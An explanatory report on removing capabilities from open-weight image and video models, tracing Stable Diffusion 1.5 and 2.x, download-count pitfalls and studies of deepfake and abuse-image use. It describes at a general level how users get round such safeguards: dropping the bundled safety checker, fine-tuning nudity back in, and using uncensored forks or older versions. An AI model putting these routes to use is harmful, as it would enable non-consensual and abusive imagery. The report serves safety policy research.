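# Removing capabilities from open-weight AI models, and how users respond

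## What developers remove from open-weight models and what users can do about it

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run and change. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. They determine how the model generates its outputs (*International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025). People who use a closed model send their requests to a company's servers, where the company can inspect or block the requests or close the account. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer cannot recall that copy or see what that person does with it.

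Developers cannot control who runs a model once they publish its weights, so some remove a capability before release, an approach called safety by omission. They may release an image generator that cannot produce nudity, or a language model that lacks detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses. People disagree about whether this achieves anything, largely because users have several ways to restore the capability.

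### How open models circulate

A checkpoint is a complete saved set of a model's weights that can run by itself. In November 2025 the German company Black Forest Labs (2025) released FLUX.2 [dev], a checkpoint with 32 billion weights that generates and edits images. Anyone can download it and run it locally, and a compressed version fits on the graphics cards in gaming computers.

Few people train a model of that size from scratch, but many modify existing ones. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, such as a few thousand drawings in one style. The result can be a whole new checkpoint or an adapter, a small file that changes what a checkpoint produces and cannot run without it. The most common kind of adapter is called LoRA. A fork is a modified version published by someone other than the developer. Many forks only compress or convert the weights so that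 the model runs on ordinary computers.

People share all this material on websites called model hubs. The largest, Hugging Face, hosts more than two million models of every kind. Civitai, which opened in late 2022, specialises in image generation. Its users share variants of the image generator Stable Diffusion and can also generate pictures on the site, according to *Civiverse* (2024), a study of the images they post.

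*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the descent of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, sorting forks into fine-tunes, adapters, compressed versions and merges (blends of several models). One of its family trees starts from IBM's language model Granite 3.1, which had 146 descendants over five generations. Of the 18 models derived directly from Granite, 13 were compressed copies and five were fine-tunes. The other 128 all descend from just two of those fine-tunes. The map relies on the parent that each uploader declares, so a fork with no declared parent does not appear in the tree.

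### Four ways to limit a model

Two image generators can both fail to produce a nude when asked, but for different reasons. If a developer deletes every nude picture from the training data, the model has no material from which to learn what an undressed body looks like, so it lacks the capability. If a developer keeps those pictures and later trains the model to decline requests for nudity, the model still has the capability.

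The first developer used data filtering, deleting material on a subject before training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls such measures uniquely durable because a downstream user cannot reactivate something the model never learned. The hard part is choosing what to delete. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists as open questions which capabilities filtering works for, how to do it well at scale, and how the contents of the training data relate to the capabilities that emerge. A developer can delete nude photographs and still leave in medical diagrams, classical sculpture and swimwear catalogues, and nobody can say in advance how much of the capability the model will develop from those.

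The second developer used refusal training, which teaches a model to decline requests that it would be able to fulfil.

Unlearning falls between the two. The developer trains the model on everything, including nude pictures, then trains it further to try to erase the unwanted part. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on open-weight models, describes unlearning as a way to erase selected knowledge or behaviour while preserving useful capabilities, and rates it as early-stage and technically demanding. If unlearning worked perfectly, the result would match the first generator. If it only suppresses the knowledge, the result is closer to the second, and testers cannot tell which has happened just by asking for a nude picture.

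Data filtering and unlearning both remove capabilities, while an external filter leaves the weights unchanged. The filter is a separate program, shipped with the model, that checks the request or the finished picture and blocks what it recognises. In the files for Runway's *stable-diffusion-v1-5*, an image model from 2022, the safety checker has its own folder next to the folders that hold the model. A user who runs the model without that folder gets the same pictures, unchecked. The *Singapore Consensus* therefore treats external safeguards on open-weight models as trivial to disable.

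Developers often combine these methods. Black Forest Labs filtered several categories of sexual material out of the training data for *FLUX.2 dev* and then ran several rounds of targeted fine-tuning, according to the model's description. The company later wrote that the fine-tuning suppresses certain concepts in the trained model, and that its licences for the most capable open-weight models require users to keep filters running (Black Forest Labs, 2026). When a headline says that somebody has "unlocked" such a model, readers can't tell whether that person retrained it on thousands of pictures or switched off a filter.

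### Why evidence about refusals does not carry over

Much of what researchers know about the fragility of open-weight safeguards comes from refusals. Hubs host a growing number of uncensored models, which are forks whose refusals somebody has removed. The two generators show why researchers need separate evidence before concluding that every other safeguard in downloadable weights is fragile too.

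The second generator's weights already contain the knowledge of what to draw, so a user who wants to uncensor it only has to change how it responds to requests. To get nudes from the first generator, a user has to supply what the developer left out. This takes a collection of suitable pictures, captions for them, computing time, and enough skill to train on them without spoiling the rest of the model. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) reports, citing earlier work, that language models can lose their safety training by accident after fine-tuning on entirely benign data, but fine-tuning the first generator on landscapes would not teach it anatomy.

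The same paper points out that existing defences against tampering mainly preserve refusals or general good behaviour, and that whether a released model can acquire a forbidden capability from new data is a separate question. Both concern tamper resistance, which is how much data, computing and skill it takes to undo a safeguard built into the weights, but they have to be measured separately. The clearest evidence that they differ comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of data filtering in language models. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, filtering text related to biological hazards out of the training data made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning that material through fine-tuning as safeguards applied after training did.

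That result covers one subject in language models, and nudity in image models may behave differently. Text about dangerous viruses is specialised, but pictures of bodies are common, and a filtered image model can already draw clothed bodies.

Users may also get around a missing capability without retraining the model, by supplying the information it lacks when they use it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that filtered language models can still use information they get from search or other tools. Image editors have a similar weakness, and Black Forest Labs treats the transformation of an uploaded photograph as a separate method of attack from the typed request.

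### What users can do

Someone who wants the missing capability can keep using an older version. When Stability AI filtered its data for Stable Diffusion 2 in 2022, for instance, the earlier versions stayed in circulation. Older versions can remain available even after a company withdraws them. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported in August 2024 that the company Runway had removed an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face. Stanford researchers had identified it as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. By 7 September, little more than a week later, a one-member community account had posted a copy, and its page, Hugging Face's *SD v1.5*, later listed 2.36 million downloads. Other people also uploaded copies, including the user ZXC172, whose page *Stable Diffusion v1.5* offers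 an "archival re-upload" and gives Runway's removal of the original page as the background.

The second option is a fork in which someone has already restored the capability. The first person to restore it pays for the data and computing, and everyone after that only has to download the result. Even if only one user in 100 can do the restoration, the other 99 can get the capability back if that user shares the file. If nobody shares it, or the hubs take it down, each user has to pay for the restoration themselves.

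Users can switch to a rival model that never lost the capability, which requires no technical skill. Misuse that moves to another model in this way instead of stopping is called displacement.

### Three senses in which a removal can survive

People who disagree about whether a removal "worked" may be judging it by different outcomes. One is that the capability stays hard to restore. Another is that most people keep using the official version, directly or as a repackaged copy. The third is that total misuse, counted across every model people could use, is lower than it would have been without the removal. The number of people using image generators may be rising, so misuse can grow from year to year even if the removal prevented some of it.

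Suppose 100,000 people use an image generator, and 1,000 of them make sexual pictures of real people without their consent. The developer then trains the next version without nude images.

Suppose first that restoring the capability is so expensive that nobody does it, and that 99,000 of the 100,000 users move to the new version. The removal has survived in the first two senses. But the remaining 1,000 are exactly the people the developer was worried about, and they keep using the old version. Misuse has not fallen at all, even though a download chart would show 99% of users on the safe model.

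If a hobbyist restores the capability in a weekend and posts the result, the removal has failed in the first sense. But perhaps only 600 of the 1,000 people look for the fork, learn to install it and continue, while the other 400, who had used whatever was easiest to get, lose interest. In that case misuse falls by 40%, even though the safeguard would fail a technical test.

A removal can also fail in the middle sense alone. If 70,000 people leave for a rival model that draws better landscapes and whose developer also filtered out nudity, the official version has lost most of its users for reasons unrelated to the removal, but misuse may still fall.

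These senses require different evidence. Researchers can measure in a laboratory the resources needed to restore a capability. Total misuse is very hard to observe because most of it happens on private machines. The middle sense seems easy to measure, since hubs publish download counts for official models and forks, and those counts have become the standard evidence on how users respond.

### What a download count records

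A model's page on Hugging Face may hold dozens of files, so the site measures downloads by counting every request for certain "query files", according to its *Models Download Stats*. The default query file is config.json, a small settings file. The count includes HEAD requests, which retrieve information about a file but none of its contents. Hugging Face can therefore record a download when a program only checks whether its copy is up to date.

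Hugging Face's rules for counting downloads vary with the model's format. For models in GGUF, a common format for repackaged copies, every GGUF file counts, so a person who downloads a whole page with ten compressed sizes is counted ten times. For image models that use Hugging Face's diffusers software, the hub counts an index file that the software loads and the large weight files that people download by hand, but it skips files in subfolders to avoid counting one download twice. The rules can also miss real downloads. In the forum thread *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, a model's publisher complained that downloads of the real model file did not affect the count, while requests for a dummy settings file unrelated to the model did.

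Hugging Face keeps two download totals, which are easy to confuse. The standard figure covers the last 30 days, as a reply in the thread *Model download statistics* explains to a researcher puzzled that a speech model's count had gone down overnight. A separate field holds the lifetime total, which should never fall. But in June 2026, a user who logged it daily reported in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026) that the lifetime count of one Qwen model had fallen from 19.7 million to 18.0 million in five days, and that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro by about 10%. Hugging Face staff called it a known issue that they were working on.

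Every download count includes some automated downloads. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) used Hugging Face's internal logs and found that a disproportionate number of downloads went to models from before 2023. They attribute these to outdated software that repeatedly loads old models without using them. The automated tests for vLLM, a popular program for running language models, fetch a small 2022 model named OPT-125M each time they run. A public figure of 1,000 downloads a month could therefore come from 1,000 people or from one test server that downloads the model about 33 times a day.

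Longpre and colleagues corrected for this by counting one download per user per day and, in their main rankings, by ignoring downloads of any model more than a year old. Outsiders cannot make the first correction because it needs the internal logs. The second correction misses older models that have been re-uploaded, because each re-upload gets a new creation date. In the ranking of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 comes second, with 2.4% of downloads, and another copy labelled as an archive has 1.1%, although the model itself dates from 2022. These downloads reflect some real demand, but the count does not show how much of it comes from people who want explicit pictures and how much from old scripts and tutorials that specify the model by name.

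Repackaged copies spread a model's downloads across even more pages. In the same study, three groups that mostly convert and compress other developers' models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads, all of which appear on the repackagers' pages instead of the original developers'. Comparing downloads of an official model and a restored version will mislead unless the totals include repackaged copies of both. Lambert and Brand (2026) exclude such copies from their fork counts in *The ATOM Report* because the same small, popular models would otherwise inflate the figures.

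Lambert and Brand also list usage that download counts miss. A company may download a model once and serve it to thousands of people from its own machines, cloud services keep stored copies, and other hubs, such as China's ModelScope, have their own traffic. Lifetime totals are also a poor guide to current use. Meta's Llama models had 476 million cumulative downloads by March 2026, yet on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models running in the cloud, Meta's share of open-model traffic fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later (the data cover only each month's ten most used open models). Lambert and Brand still find that the available measures of usage correlate strongly with downloads. Longpre and colleagues trust OpenRouter less, because of its limited selection of models and users, and consider cleaned-up download data the best measure available. Both groups study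 broad trends among major developers, where such errors tend to cancel out. The errors matter much more for a single fork with a few thousand downloads.

Civitai counts downloads differently, with one total for each model and another for each version of it. *Models*, a page of Civitai's technical documentation, gives a live example of a popular anime checkpoint with 1,272,529 downloads, of which 215,627 are for the version from December 2025. Counts by version can show whether people stay with an old release after a new one appears. Rankings cover all time unless the user picks a year, month, week or day. However, the documentation contains no rule for repeated or automated downloads, and Civitai notes that third-party downloading tools use the public interface described there. Many models also run on the site, so a person can use one heavily without downloading it.

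On both hubs, download counts for an official checkpoint can include people who are getting around the removal. Someone who restores a capability with an adapter also needs the official checkpoint, and may download it from the official page.

Model hubs cannot track how a file is used after it is downloaded. One download may lead to a single test picture or a hundred thousand. According to *Civiverse*, users posted an average of 13,429 new pictures a day to Civitai in September 2023, but people who make abusive images have good reason not to post them. Publishers don't know how their models are used either. In *Analytics for model downloads*, James told Hugging Face that his group's model had a million downloads and that he had no answer when people asked how anyone was using it. The reply was that the hub could offer only daily, weekly or monthly totals.

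## The view that users go around the removal

Critics of removing capabilities argue that it mostly changes which model people download, because anyone who wants the capability can keep using an older release or train it back into the new one. If the critics are right, removal makes the model worse for ordinary users and barely slows down the people the developer was worried about.

Their best example is Stable Diffusion 2.0, which Stability AI released in November 2022. A forum user had described the likely outcome a month earlier, in a thread about version 1.5. Runway, which had helped to develop Stable Diffusion, published that version in October 2022, and Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take it down as a leak of its intellectual property. In the thread, *Report : Legal issue(s)*, julien-c announced the request on Hugging Face's behalf. Runway's chief executive replied that there had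 been no breach and thanked Stability AI for donating the computing time, and Stability AI then dropped the request. One user in the thread suspected that Stability AI had been holding the model back until it could make sexual deepfakes harder to produce, and wrote that such restrictions would "only result in fewer people deciding to upgrade".

So when the filtered version came out, people already had a free and nearly new alternative without the filter.

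### What the filter took out

Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2.0 from scratch on part of LAION-5B, a public collection of billions of captioned pictures that the nonprofit LAION had gathered from the web. To keep out sexual images, Stability AI used LAION's classifier, which estimates the probability that a picture is unsafe. According to the *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, the company discarded every picture with an estimated probability above 10%.

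Suppose the classifier gives a mountain landscape a score of 0.01, a woman at a desk 0.04, a swimmer on a beach 0.3, a Renaissance nude 0.9 and a pornographic photograph 0.99. With a threshold of 0.1, only the landscape and the woman at the desk stay in the training data. The filter removes the swimmer even though that picture isn't pornographic. A low threshold lets very little sexual material through, but it also removes many harmless pictures, nearly all of them pictures of people.

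### What the new text encoder lost

Version 2.0 also got worse, for a different reason, at imitating artists and depicting celebrities. Users of the earlier versions often added an artist's name to their requests, most famously that of Greg Rutkowski, who paints fantasy scenes for games. In 2.0, his name and those of many celebrities no longer had the desired effect.

The cause was a new text encoder, the component that turns a typed request into the numbers that guide image generation. An encoder learns from its own set of captioned pictures, so it recognises a name only if the name appeared often enough in that set. The 1.x versions used OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data OpenAI had not disclosed. Version 2.0 used OpenCLIP, which LAION trained on public data. "OpenAI had loads of celebrities and artists, LAION does not," wrote Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, according to The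 Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*.

Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*, separates the two changes in the same way, though he thinks it reasonable to assume that Stability AI also wanted to avoid lawsuits from artists and celebrities. The Algorithmic Bridge's newsletter essay *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* differs slightly, saying that Stability AI deliberately removed well-known modern artists' names from the captions. Both accounts agree that the artists' pictures were still in the training data and that the nudity filter was not what made their names useless. The two changes are harder to separate for celebrities, because a filter that removes many pictures of people probably removes some pictures of famous people.

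Both changes also hinder the same kind of misuse. To make a nude picture of a film star from her name alone, a model has to be able to depict both her and a nude body, and version 2.0 was worse at both. Some users expected these losses to be temporary. The design site Creative Bloq quotes one who told the others not to "freak out", because they would soon be able to generate naked celebrities again. Anyone could train the model on more data and release their own version.

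### The complaints and Mostaque's replies

Users accused Stability AI of censorship and of restricting artistic freedom. Unstable Diffusion, a group that built models for sexual images, planned a crowdfunding campaign for unrestricted models. The Decoder reported that one of the group's moderators compared image generators to paintbrushes, which do not limit what an artist can draw. In the main Stable Diffusion forum, the mildest comments that The Algorithmic Bridge found included "a step back" and "a regression", and people were angriest about the loss of artists' names.

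Mostaque said that people who missed sexual content could fine-tune it back in. He described the model as a pizza base that the community could add its own toppings to, and argued that adding material to a trained model is much easier than removing it.

He also said that a single open model should not contain both sexual content and children. "So get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW," he wrote. He added that none of his critics could explain why anyone should publish a model with both. Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, gives the technical reason in *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, a case study for the Partnership on AI. A model trained on adult sexual content and ordinary pictures of children can combine the two, even if its training data contained no abusive images. Thorn therefore advises developers not to train one model on both.

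Mostaque's replies are hard to reconcile. Version 2.0 was still trained on pictures of children, so a user who follows his advice and fine-tunes it on sexual images creates the combination he said an open model must not have. The filter kept Stability AI from publishing that combination, but anyone else could still make it. Critics see this as close to an admission that the removal would not last.

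The admission matters less if few people can do the fine-tuning. A reader commenting on The Algorithmic Bridge's essay thought that only companies could afford to add art and nudity back, citing NovelAI, which fine-tuned Stable Diffusion and charges for access to the result. The same reader said the problem affects open models in particular. Midjourney runs its image generator as a closed service and can block requests, so it can train on sexual images. Stability AI could not see what people typed, so it had to filter the training data, which does more damage to the pictures.

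### What version 2.1 concedes

Stability AI relented within weeks and released version 2.1, with a looser filter, on 7 December 2022. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the company explained that the data for 2.0 had improved images of architecture, interiors, wildlife and landscapes, but the filter had removed so many pictures of people that users had to work harder to get good images of them. The company wrote that the new filter still removed adult content but produced fewer false positives.

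Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* gives the new threshold as 0.98. In the example above, the filter would now remove only the pornographic photograph and keep both the swimmer and the Renaissance nude, which scored 0.9. How much nudity this let back in depends on how the real scores are distributed. If the classifier scores nearly all pornography above 0.98, the looser filter still catches most of it. Comparing the sexual content of pictures from each version is therefore a better test than comparing thresholds. The model card is easy to misread because its opening description gives 0.98, while its paragraph on training data still gives the "conservative" 0.1. Microsoft's catalogue entry, *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, repeats both numbers.

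Stability AI made 2.1 by taking the smaller 2.0 model, which had gone through 1.4 million training steps, and training it for another 220,000 on data from the looser filter. Each step used 2,048 pictures, so the extra training processed about 450 million pictures, counting repeats. A hobbyist could not match this, but somebody who only wants nudity back may need far less training, because Stability AI was trying to improve pictures of people in general.

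By raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.98, Stability AI conceded that it could not use this classifier to filter out only nudity. The stricter threshold it chose in November had made the model noticeably worse at drawing clothed people. The change also shows how weak a developer's position is once older versions are in circulation. A company that runs a closed service can replace the old model for everyone at once, but Stability AI had to persuade people to leave version 1.5, and each loss of quality from the filter gave them a reason to stay. This part of the critics' argument does not depend on anybody wanting sexual images.

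### Version 1.5 after its release

Version 1.5 had been trained on the same collection, LAION-5B, with explicit pictures of adults left in. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, published in December 2023, Thiel (2023) of the Stanford Internet Observatory compared the collection with digital fingerprints of known child sexual abuse images and used classifiers to look for others. He found many hundreds of known images, along with new candidates that outside organisations then verified. LAION took the collection offline and published a cleaned version in August 2024, but this does not change the weights of models that people have already downloaded.

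Version 1.5 remained popular after the finding. In August 2024 Jeff Allen, a data scientist at the Integrity Institute, found that people and programs had downloaded it from Hugging Face more than six million times in the previous month. That made it the most popular image generator on the site, 21 months after the release of its filtered successor. David Evan Harris and David Willner reported the figure in *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (IEEE Spectrum, 2024).

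While Harris and Willner were asking the hubs why they still hosted the model, its page on Hugging Face disappeared. Hugging Face said it had not removed the page and referred them to Runway, which did not respond. Thorn thinks Runway probably withdrew the model because of such questions, but nobody has confirmed the reason. A spokesperson for Stability AI, which had tried to claim version 1.5 as its property two years earlier, stressed that the company had neither released nor maintained the model.

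The withdrawal had little effect on availability. Civitai still offered the model and hundreds of forks, and copies soon appeared on Hugging Face. Runway had little power to prevent this because the licence gives everyone a perpetual and irrevocable right to reproduce and distribute the model, as a user in julien-c's thread had pointed out in 2022. flishh's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes one of the copies as a mirror of the page that Runway had deprecated and notes that it has no connection to the company. When a user reported in aki0327's *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404* that the original page no longer worked, the reply pointed to another copy with the same content.

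The most recent download count available for a single copy is 2.36 million, listed on one community account's page. This does not show a decline from the earlier six million, because it covers only one of several copies. Longpre and colleagues' ranking of recent uploads, in which a copy of version 1.5 came second, is stronger evidence that demand continued.

Likes are a cruder measure than downloads, but automated downloads do not inflate them. Runway's page had about 11,200 likes shortly before it disappeared. The official page for 2.1, Stability AI's *stable-diffusion-2-1*, had about 4,030 roughly a year later, despite having had longer to accumulate them.

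### The filtered versions have disappeared too

Stability AI's own pages for the 2.x models have since gone offline. In mid-December 2025 a student on an online course, posting as xzhang14, reported in *Repository Not Found for url* that an exercise gave an error when it tried to fetch the 2.0 base model from Hugging Face. The course staff fixed the exercise by adding their own copy. Other users got the same kind of error for the main 2.0 and 2.1 pages. Stability AI may have deleted the pages or made them private; a visitor would see the same error either way. Microsoft's catalogue still lists version 2.1.

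The response resembled the one to Runway's withdrawal, on a smaller scale. Users pointed one another to unofficial copies. In the forum thread *Stable Diffusion 2.1*, one person missed the model's "unique aesthetic" and handling of colour and asked somebody to restore it. Another offered to pay for hosting, and a third set up a working demonstration.

This weakens one argument critics might draw from the history of version 1.5. The quick return of a withdrawn model does not prove that people want what its successor lacks, because users also copied and missed the filtered model. People have built courses, programs and habits around both models, but far more did so with version 1.5, and that difference still needs an explanation.

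### Did people stay for the sexual content?

The critics argue that Stability AI removed sexual content and users stayed with the version that had it, so users went around the removal. But the filter was only one of the differences between the versions.

| Version | Released | Text encoder | Sexual images in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | October 2022 | CLIP, from OpenAI | Explicit pictures of adults included |
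| 2.0 | November 2022 | OpenCLIP, from LAION | Pictures scoring above 0.1 removed |
| 2.1 | December 2022 | OpenCLIP, from LAION | Threshold raised to 0.98 for the last part of training |

None of the three models combines the old encoder with a strict filter, or the new encoder with no filter. Someone who preferred 1.5 to 2.0 may have wanted nudity, images in Greg Rutkowski's style, or both, and downloads don't reveal which.

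The complaints from 2022 suggest that the encoder mattered a great deal. In *29th November 2022*, a blog note from the week after the release, Willison (2022) explained why 2.0 was so different. He wrote that the new encoder had broken many of the old tricks, such as using Rutkowski's name to get high-quality fantasy art, while negative prompts (listing what the picture should not contain) now worked extremely well. His explanation did not mention nudity. People who had spent months learning to write prompts for the earlier model had to learn again for 2.0.

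Version 2.1 provides a partial test of whether poor anatomy was the main reason users stayed with 1.5, because it kept the new encoder but repaired much of the damage to pictures of people. If anatomy had been the main reason, users should have moved to 2.1, but the download figures from 2024 suggest that most did not. That leaves the missing names and the remaining limits on nudity as possible reasons. Version 2.1 had both, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Some users may also have disliked 2.0 and seen little reason to try 2.1 a few weeks later.

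Adapters gave people another reason to stay with version 1.5. Stability AI had trained 2.0 from scratch with a different encoder, so adapters made for the 1.x versions did not work with it. A user with 50 adapters for 1.5 would have had to find or train 50 new ones. Aki0327, who could not reach Runway's page, wanted the model for DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method that teaches a model one subject from as few as five to ten pictures. After the withdrawal, muhammad-mujtaba-ai wrote in *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 taken down* that users of an add-on built for version 1.5 should get the model from somewhere else. Once enough people have built on a model, new users choose it for its adapters and add-ons, even if the first users chose it for other reasons.

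Version 1.5 runs on modest graphics cards, which helps to explain why people still use it instead of Flux and other leading open image models, which are many times larger. But hardware does little to explain why they would choose it over 2.1, because the smaller 2.1 model has only 0.9 billion weights and could also have run on old computers.

The role of habit is harder to judge, but Runway's withdrawal of its model was an unintended test. Scripts that fetched the model from Runway's page stopped working until somebody changed the address, so the later downloads don't come from forgotten scripts. Not all of them reflect a new decision by the user, though, because the maintainer of a popular program can change the address once for all its users. People who republish the model don't necessarily recommend it. The description of one archived copy calls the model several major generations out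 of date.

Thorn found that version 1.5 remained the most popular base model among offenders in online communities dedicated to child sexual abuse, a group whose motive is not in doubt. Most of them used forks that hobbyists had trained further on adult sexual content, rather than the original model. Thorn concludes that cleaning the original developers' data would probably have had a limited effect unless those hobbyists had also cleaned theirs, but it still calls clean data a necessary foundation.

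This is the critics' best evidence, because the people a filter most needs to stop had a way around it. But it doesn't show why the hobbyists mostly built on version 1.5 when they could have started from 2.1. Perhaps the filter made 2.1 a poor starting point for sexual content. In that case, the removal did make the capability harder to restore, and the filter might have worked if the older, unfiltered 1.5 had never existed. Or perhaps the hobbyists chose 1.5 for its encoder and tools, like everyone else, in which case the filter would have made little difference whether or not 1.5 existed.

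### What evidence would separate the explanations

The most direct test would be to train four models that differ only in the encoder (old or new) and the filter (strict or none), including the versions Stability AI never released, then give each to 1,000 people and count how many still use it after three months. Suppose 700 people keep the model with the old encoder and no filter, 650 keep the one with the old encoder and the filter, 400 keep the one with the new encoder and no filter, and 350 keep the one with both changes. The encoder would then have driven away 300 people in every 1,000 and the filter 50. If the filter had instead driven away 300 and the encoder 50, the test would prove the critics right.

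Training four such models would be expensive, but comparing forks of version 2.1 could be a cheaper substitute. Some forks might restore nudity and others the lost artists' styles. If the loss of sexual content kept people on 1.5, the forks with nudity should have attracted many of them to 2.1, and the forks with artists' styles few. The comparison would have to account for the quality of each fork, because a badly made one will attract few users whatever it restores.

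Sites that run several versions also have records of what users type. If sexual content was the reason for staying, people who ask only for landscapes and spaceships should have moved to 2.1 at a much higher rate than people who ask for nudes. If both groups stayed on 1.5 at similar rates, something else kept them there. Hugging Face might be able to tell from its internal logs which adapters each account downloads along with version 1.5. The base models of Civitai's most downloaded adapters are a rough public substitute for that data.

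None of these tests would be good at detecting a small group of determined misusers. If 1% of the people on version 1.5 stayed to make sexual images of real people, the other 99% would dominate every average. The filter could then seem to have no bearing on users' choices, even though it had failed to stop the people it was meant for. Researchers have to study that 1% directly, as Thorn did with offenders.

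## The view that removal reduces misuse even when users can leave

Supporters of capability removal accept that a determined person can get around it, but they expect most people to use whatever model is popular and easy to install. If that model is bad at generating sexual images, fewer people will make them. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for this view. It covers sexual images and videos of real people made without consent, including images of children.

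The paper argues that a developer who filters sexual material out of the training data gets a model that is worse at producing it. Anyone can train the capability back in, as the paper acknowledges, but most users won't make the effort. The effort required mainly deters casual misusers, many of them teenagers with few technical skills. A handful of models account for most of the sexual content, so their developers can reduce the total even if some users switch to other models. The paper concludes that developers "foreseeably contribute" to avoidable harm when they release a capable video model without effective filtering or later safeguards.

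### Which video models people use for sexual content

To measure how concentrated the use of video models is, Kamachee and colleagues listed the general-purpose ones on Hugging Face that dated from 2024 or later and had more than 10,000 downloads in the month before 8 October 2025. These belonged to ten families. They then looked at more than 50 websites, apps, Discord servers and Telegram groups, most of which had no way to count models or videos. They chose Civitai and a separate site that archives its models to escape moderation, along with six Reddit forums that each have over 100,000 members. Three of the forums are for sexual content.

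On Reddit they searched for each model's name and counted the results. On Civitai and the archive they counted models with the adult-content filter on and then off, and took the difference as the number of sexual models. For videos on Civitai they counted the results for "nude", "naked" and "NSFW" (not safe for work). They did not search for abusive videos, for legal and ethical reasons, and assumed that the models people use for sexual content in general are also the ones people use for abuse.

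The table shows five of the ten families. In each cell, the first figure is the family's share of sexual results and the second is its share of other results.

| Model family | Reddit | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 40% / 16% | 62% / 41% | 94% / 91% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 46% / 24% | 8% / 9% | no data |
| HunyuanVideo | 6% / 9% | 16% / 24% | 5% / 3% |
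| LTX-Video | 0.5% / 11% | 6% / 3% | 1% / 6% |
| Mochi 1 | 0.2% / 4% | 0.7% / 14% | no data |

Wan, from the Chinese company Alibaba, accounts for 94% of the sexual videos on Civitai, but this mostly reflects its general popularity, since it also accounts for 91% of the other videos. Its lead in sexual content is clearer among the models that people share. Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion ranks differently across the sites, with the largest share of results in the sexual forums but only 8% of the sexual models.

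*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026), a later study, used a different method and looked at abuse directly. The researchers collected 41 days of posts from a 4chan board where people ask strangers to make sexual images of somebody. They found 24,105 such images and videos and estimated which model had produced each one. By their estimates, Wan accounted for 66.5% of the videos, and the Stable Diffusion family for about 42% of the images. This supports the claim that a few models dominate and makes the assumption about sexual content and abuse more plausible.

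### What the developers disclosed about their data

If filtering explains these patterns, the models that people use most for sexual content should be the unfiltered ones. Wan doesn't fit, because Alibaba's technical report describes scoring all the training data for sexual content and filtering it. The description is one sentence long and gives no threshold, and Alibaba did not reply when Kamachee and colleagues asked for details. The developers of another model, CogVideoX, told the researchers by email that they had filtered their data, but also gave no details. The researchers found no mention of filtering in the English-language reports for the other eight families. None of the ten developers described any unlearning, or any test of whether fine-tuning would bring sexual content back.

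Kamachee and colleagues infer from Wan's popularity that its filter was weak. They may be right, since a filter can be as loose as the one for Stable Diffusion 2.1. But this reasoning makes the theory impossible to test, because if a filtered model with little sexual use counts as a success, and one with heavy sexual use must have had a bad filter, no usage figure can count against filtering.

Mochi 1 also fits the theory poorly. Its developer reports no filtering, but the model accounts for 14% of the non-sexual results on Civitai and the archive and under 1% of the sexual ones. Either the developer filtered the data without mentioning it, or something else about Mochi discourages people from using it to make sexual content. The video data therefore show that use is concentrated, but provide very little evidence about whether filtering reduces it.

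### What 128 search results can show

The paper's evidence that filtering works comes from three generations of Stable Diffusion: 1.x, the filtered 2.x and SDXL, a larger model that Stability AI released in July 2023. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for images from each generation, using the same three sexual terms. They got at least 179,345 results for 1.x, 128 for 2.x and at least 300,000 for SDXL. The two large totals are minimums because Civitai displays at most 100,000 results per search. All three SDXL searches reached that limit, so the true number could be much higher.

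These numbers look like overwhelming evidence for filtering, and the paper calls the episode a "notable empirical success story", but the numbers may also be low because hardly anybody used 2.x for anything. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need the total number of images people posted with each generation, which the paper doesn't give.

An invented example shows why the total number of images matters. Suppose people posted 400,000 images made with 1.x, of which 220,000 (55%) were sexual. That percentage is realistic, since 55% of the images posted to Civitai in October 2023 were marked as not safe for work in the *Civiverse* data. Suppose they also posted 100,000 images made with 2.x, of which 128 were sexual. Only about one in 800 would be sexual, so 2.x would have plenty of users, who rarely used it for sex. But if they posted just 233 images made with 2.x, the same 128 would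 be 55% of the total, as with 1.x, and the filter would have had no visible effect on what people did with the model. A search for sexual terms would return 128 results in both cases.

The paper contains a partial substitute for the missing number. Kamachee and colleagues also counted the models on Civitai that carry a sexual tag and calculated their ratio to the models that don't. Dividing each count by that ratio gives a rough number of models without the tag.

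| Generation | Sexual models | Sexual models per 100 ordinary ones | Ordinary models (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | 37,075 | 49 | about 75,700 |
| 2.x | 186 | 20 | about 930 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 69 | about 27,600 |

Civitai had about 200 times as many sexual models for 1.x as for 2.x, but it also had about 80 times as many ordinary ones, so most of the gap exists because 2.x was less popular in general. The remaining difference is a factor of about two and a half, which could be the effect of the filter. That difference is real, but far smaller than the one between 179,345 and 128.

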